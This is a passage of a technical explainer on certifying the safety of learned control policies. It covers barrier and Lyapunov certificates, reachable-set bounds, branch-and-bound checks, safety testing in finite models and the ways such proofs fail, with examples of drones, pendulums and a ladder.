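The computation needed to certify one ball of start states grows only polynomially with the number of coordinates, which makes it possible to certify the drone's surroundings ten times a second in flight. But covering a whole 12-dimensional unit cube with a regular grid of balls would take about $10^{15}$ of them, if each had a radius of 0.1 in straight-line distance.

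### Certifying from sampled transitions

The drone certificate requires known dynamics. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, in *LUCID*, instead estimate the dynamics from a finite set of transitions, each consisting of a state and the state that followed it. Their software then looks for a barrier function $B \ge 0$ that satisfies three conditions:

$$B(x) \le \eta \ \text{ in start states}, \qquad B(x) \ge 1 \ \text{ in unsafe states}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[B(x') \mid x] - B(x) \le c \ \text{ everywhere}$$

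Here $x'$ is the state after $x$. The probability of staying safe for $T$ steps is then at least $1 - (\eta + cT)$. To see why, suppose each run stops when it first enters the unsafe region. The average of $B$ starts at $\eta$ or less and rises by at most $c$ per step, so it is at most $\eta + cT$ at the end. $B$ is at least 1 at the end of every run that entered the unsafe region, so the share of such runs is also at most $\eta + cT$.

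The third condition has to hold in states without data. The software estimates the expected next value of $B$ as a weighted sum over the recorded transitions, using a Gaussian kernel to measure how similar each recorded state is to $x$. This assumes the system behaves smoothly at the scale of the kernel. The barrier is a sum of a few sine and cosine waves. Because these waves can't change abruptly, conditions that hold with an extra margin on a fine enough grid also hold between the grid points.

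Casablanca and colleagues used 1,000 transitions for each test system:

| System | Coordinates | Steps | Lower limit on safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 1 | 15 | 93.1% | 1 second |
| First nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 63.2% | 4.6 minutes |
| Second nonlinear system | 2 | 5 | 51.6% | 3.3 minutes |
| Car overtaking under a neural network's control | 3 | 5 | 53.7% | 94 minutes |

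Simulations from selected start states gave safety rates of about 95 to 100 per cent. The certified limits are much lower, partly because they must hold for every start state in a continuous set. They also weaken as runs get longer. For the first nonlinear system, $\eta$ is about 0.18 and $c$ about 0.04, so the limit would fall to zero after a little over 20 steps.

Two features of the experiments weaken the result further. These certificates hold for the model fitted to the data, not for the true system. The method can allow for the difference by tightening the third condition, but the user has to know how much tightening is enough. The reported limits are also the best of several settings. The extended version of the paper, *LUCID* (2025), lists other settings for the linear system with limits as low as 74.9 per cent.

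The method also assumes that the recorded states are spread uniformly over the state space. It fills gaps between samples but was not designed for a large region that a recording policy never entered. On the ladder, it would need data from runs that started on rungs 8 to 15.

### Computing reachable sets from a model

With a known model, engineers can calculate, without running a policy, which states it could reach. They start with a box that contains every possible start state, calculate limits on the policy network's output over that box, and use the model to find a new box that contains every possible next state. They repeat this for as many steps as they need. If no box touches the unsafe region, every run from the first box is safe for that many steps. If one of the later boxes lies entirely inside the first, those runs stay within the computed boxes forever.

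The simplest way to bound a network's output is to carry a lower and upper limit for each number through the network, layer by layer. These limits are always valid but can be very loose. Suppose the next state is $x - 0.5u$ and the network's output is $u = x$. The true next state is $0.5x$, so states between $-1$ and $1$ move to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. But if the calculation treats $x$ and $u$ as independent numbers between $-1$ and $1$, it gives a range from $-1.5$ to $1.5$. After ten steps, the computed range extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true range extends to about 0.001.

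Dividing the start range into 20 equal pieces reduces the computed range after one step to $\pm 0.55$, but if every coordinate is split this finely, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A better method tracks how the output depends on the input. Here it would retain the relation $u = x$ and give the exact range. Programs such as α,β-CROWN track this dependence with linear bounds, which work well when the network is close to linear within each box.

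### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

A Lyapunov or barrier function can prove safety for an unlimited time without computing each step. Unlike a certificate learned from recorded trajectories, a formal proof has to establish its conditions in every state of a region. For a system without randomness, whose next state is $f(x, \pi(x), d)$ under a disturbance $d$, the barrier conditions are

$$B(x) \le 0 \ \text{ in start states}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \ \text{ in unsafe states}, \qquad B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B\big(f(x,\pi(x),d)\big) \le 0$$

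The last condition must hold for every permitted disturbance. A run, which starts with $B \le 0$, can then never reach a state where $B$ is positive.

A Lyapunov function $V$ also proves that the system approaches its goal. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train one network for $V$ and another for the controller. Their systems move continuously in time according to $\dot x = f(x,\pi(x)) + G\,d$, where the disturbance $d$ is no larger than a known limit $\epsilon(x)$ and the matrix $G$ describes where it acts. Apart from the goal, where $V$ is zero, the conditions are

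$$V(x) > 0, \qquad \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) + \big\|\nabla V(x)^\top G\big\|\,\epsilon(x) \le -\omega(x)$$

where $\omega(x)$ is positive. The left side of the second condition is the fastest rate at which $V$ can change when the disturbance pushes in the worst direction. The condition applies outside a small ball around the goal, because a persistent disturbance can always keep the system slightly off target. If it holds throughout a region $V(x) \le c$ that contains the ball, no run can leave that region.

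For a pendulum with a strong motor, the proven region covered 72 to 75 per cent of the states considered. A standard linear controller's region covered 23 per cent, and an earlier neural method's region covered 29 per cent.

### Checking every state in a region

To check a condition such as $\Phi(x) \ge 0$ over a continuous region, Wei and colleagues use branch and bound. The algorithm calculates $\Phi$ at the centre of a box and subtracts the largest possible change in $\Phi$ within the box. If the result is positive, the condition holds for the whole box. If $\Phi$ is negative at the centre, the algorithm has found a violation. Otherwise it splits the box in two and checks both halves.

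This is Lipschitz covering with boxes that adapt to the margin, so the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. Using the slope of $\Phi$ as well as its value reduces the number needed. For a smooth condition with eight coordinates, making the tolerance ten times finer can multiply the worst-case number of boxes by $10^8$ without slopes but only by $10^4$ with them.

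The next table shows how long it took to check that $V$ decreases. The new algorithm ran on a graphics processor, whereas the solver dReal, which many earlier studies used, runs only on ordinary processors.

| System | Coordinates | New algorithm | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds | 16 minutes, or over 1 hour |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 13 seconds | over 4 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 minutes | over 6 hours |
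| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | over 12 hours |

If each additional pair of coordinates multiplied the time by 50, the full drone, which has twelve coordinates, would take nearly three years. This estimate is rough because the systems also differ in other ways.

Other recent proofs concern systems of similar or smaller size. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal to verify a controller for a system with three coordinates, in which the controller holds an iron ball at a chosen height. The Lyapunov function also decreased in some states outside the certified region, so the controller probably works in more states than the proof covers.

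Many methods use failed checks to improve the controller. In this *counterexample loop*, a program trains the controller and the Lyapunov function on sampled states, and a solver then searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the training data and trains again. The certificate is complete once the solver proves that no such state exists. If the loop runs out of time first, the policy's safety remains undecided.

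*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) shows how much a trajectory-based check can miss. On the cart-pole and the planar drone, controllers trained without the counterexample loop always passed the trajectory-based check but failed both stricter checks. Failing a stricter check doesn't prove that a controller is unsafe, since the Lyapunov function may be at fault. The paper confirmed some of its systems only by empirical tests, without a formal proof.

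### Dividing a finite state space into safe and unsafe parts

When a model has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, testers can classify every state as safe or unsafe without querying the policy in each one. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) calculates two probabilities of staying safe for every state. The optimistic estimate assumes that the policy makes the safest choice wherever it hasn't been tested, and the pessimistic estimate assumes that it makes the most dangerous one. A state is proven safe when its pessimistic estimate reaches the required level, and proven unsafe when its optimistic estimate falls below that level. The testers then query the policy in the undecided states where its choice matters most, update the estimates and repeat.

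Suppose engineers know that rung 10 of the ladder always breaks and every other rung is sound. They first query the policy on rung 9, where its choice matters most because climbing is fatal and letting go is safe. If the policy lets go, this one query proves that rungs 0 to 9 are all safe start states, whatever the policy does on the rungs below. If the policy climbs, rung 9 is also unsafe, and the engineers query rung 8 next.

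On a grid with lava and slippery tiles, 33 queries were enough to classify all 196 states as safe or unsafe under a policy that had always trained from the same start state. Of these, 145 were safe and 51 were unsafe. Random querying needed nearly one query per state. A second policy, trained from start states all over the grid, was safe from every state where safety was possible. This result is consistent with the idea that varied training data help, but a comparison of two policies is too small to establish that.

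Pranger and colleagues also classified 25,517 states in a model of a drone flying between buildings in wind. Other researchers had designed the drone's policies to be safe, but the policy for the strongest wind noise was unsafe in 775 states where a better choice would have kept the drone safe.

One study of an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. If all the tested states passed, it labelled the whole group safe. This needed up to five times fewer tests but no longer proved safety, because an untested state in the group may still be unsafe.

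### How such proofs fail

A correct proof can lead to a false conclusion about the real system if its model of that system is wrong. For example, a proof might show that a drone can stop within 10 metres. If the real drone carries a heavier camera than the model assumes, it might brake 10 per cent less sharply and need 11.1 metres, so it would hit a wall 10.5 metres away. The proof would still be valid for the lighter drone in the model.

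Disturbances can also exceed the assumed limit. In the earlier calculation for a drone's path, doubling the disturbance raises the possible deviation after 15 steps from 0.42 to 0.64, which may be more than the certified margin allows. Even if gusts exceed the limit in only one step per million, independently of each other, a drone making fifty decisions per second has a 16 per cent chance of meeting such a gust within an hour. The limits also do not cover battery and sensor faults, like those behind the excluded crashes in the drone race.

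Policies that act on camera images are even harder to verify. An 84 by 84 pixel greyscale image has 7,056 values, far too many for a grid. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise, so a proof over all of them would require the policy to behave safely on images no camera produces. A narrower proof needs a model of which images can occur in each physical state, including changes in light, dirt and reflections. Engineers can instead estimate position and velocity from the image and certify a ball of states around the estimate. They must then show that the true state always lies inside the ball, usually with evidence from recorded images.

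A region may also be too large to check in the time available. Engineers can certify a smaller region, use a simpler network or accept looser limits, but each leaves some safe states without a proof.

### Proving that a region is unreachable

Engineers don't need to certify a policy's behaviour in an unvisited region if they can prove that no run will enter it. Suppose a policy for climbing a ladder with rungs 0 to 15 always lets go on rung 7. Since no action skips a rung, a run that starts on rung 0 can never reach rungs 8 to 15. A rotten rung 10, or a wrong prediction by the value network there, can't affect the run. The proof needs no data from those rungs, but it fails if the policy has even a small chance of climbing from rung 7 by mistake.

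Barrier and Lyapunov functions prove the same thing for continuous systems. In the pendulum example, a run that starts inside the proven region can't enter the remaining quarter of the states. Computed reachable sets work too, because they contain every state the system can reach and usually some it can't. A region entirely outside the computed set is therefore unreachable, but one that overlaps the set may or may not be reachable. In the example with $u = x$, the loose calculation allowed a next state of 1.2, although the system could not get beyond 0.5.

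Such a proof holds only for the start states, disturbance limits and policy it assumes. It no longer applies if an operator launches the drone from outside the assumed start region, and retraining the policy means checking everything again. Retraining doesn't invalidate a barrier that works independently of the policy, such as a physical stop or a fallback controller that takes over before the system leaves a proven region. For example, a locked gate above rung 7 would keep any policy off the higher rungs, including one that always tries to climb.
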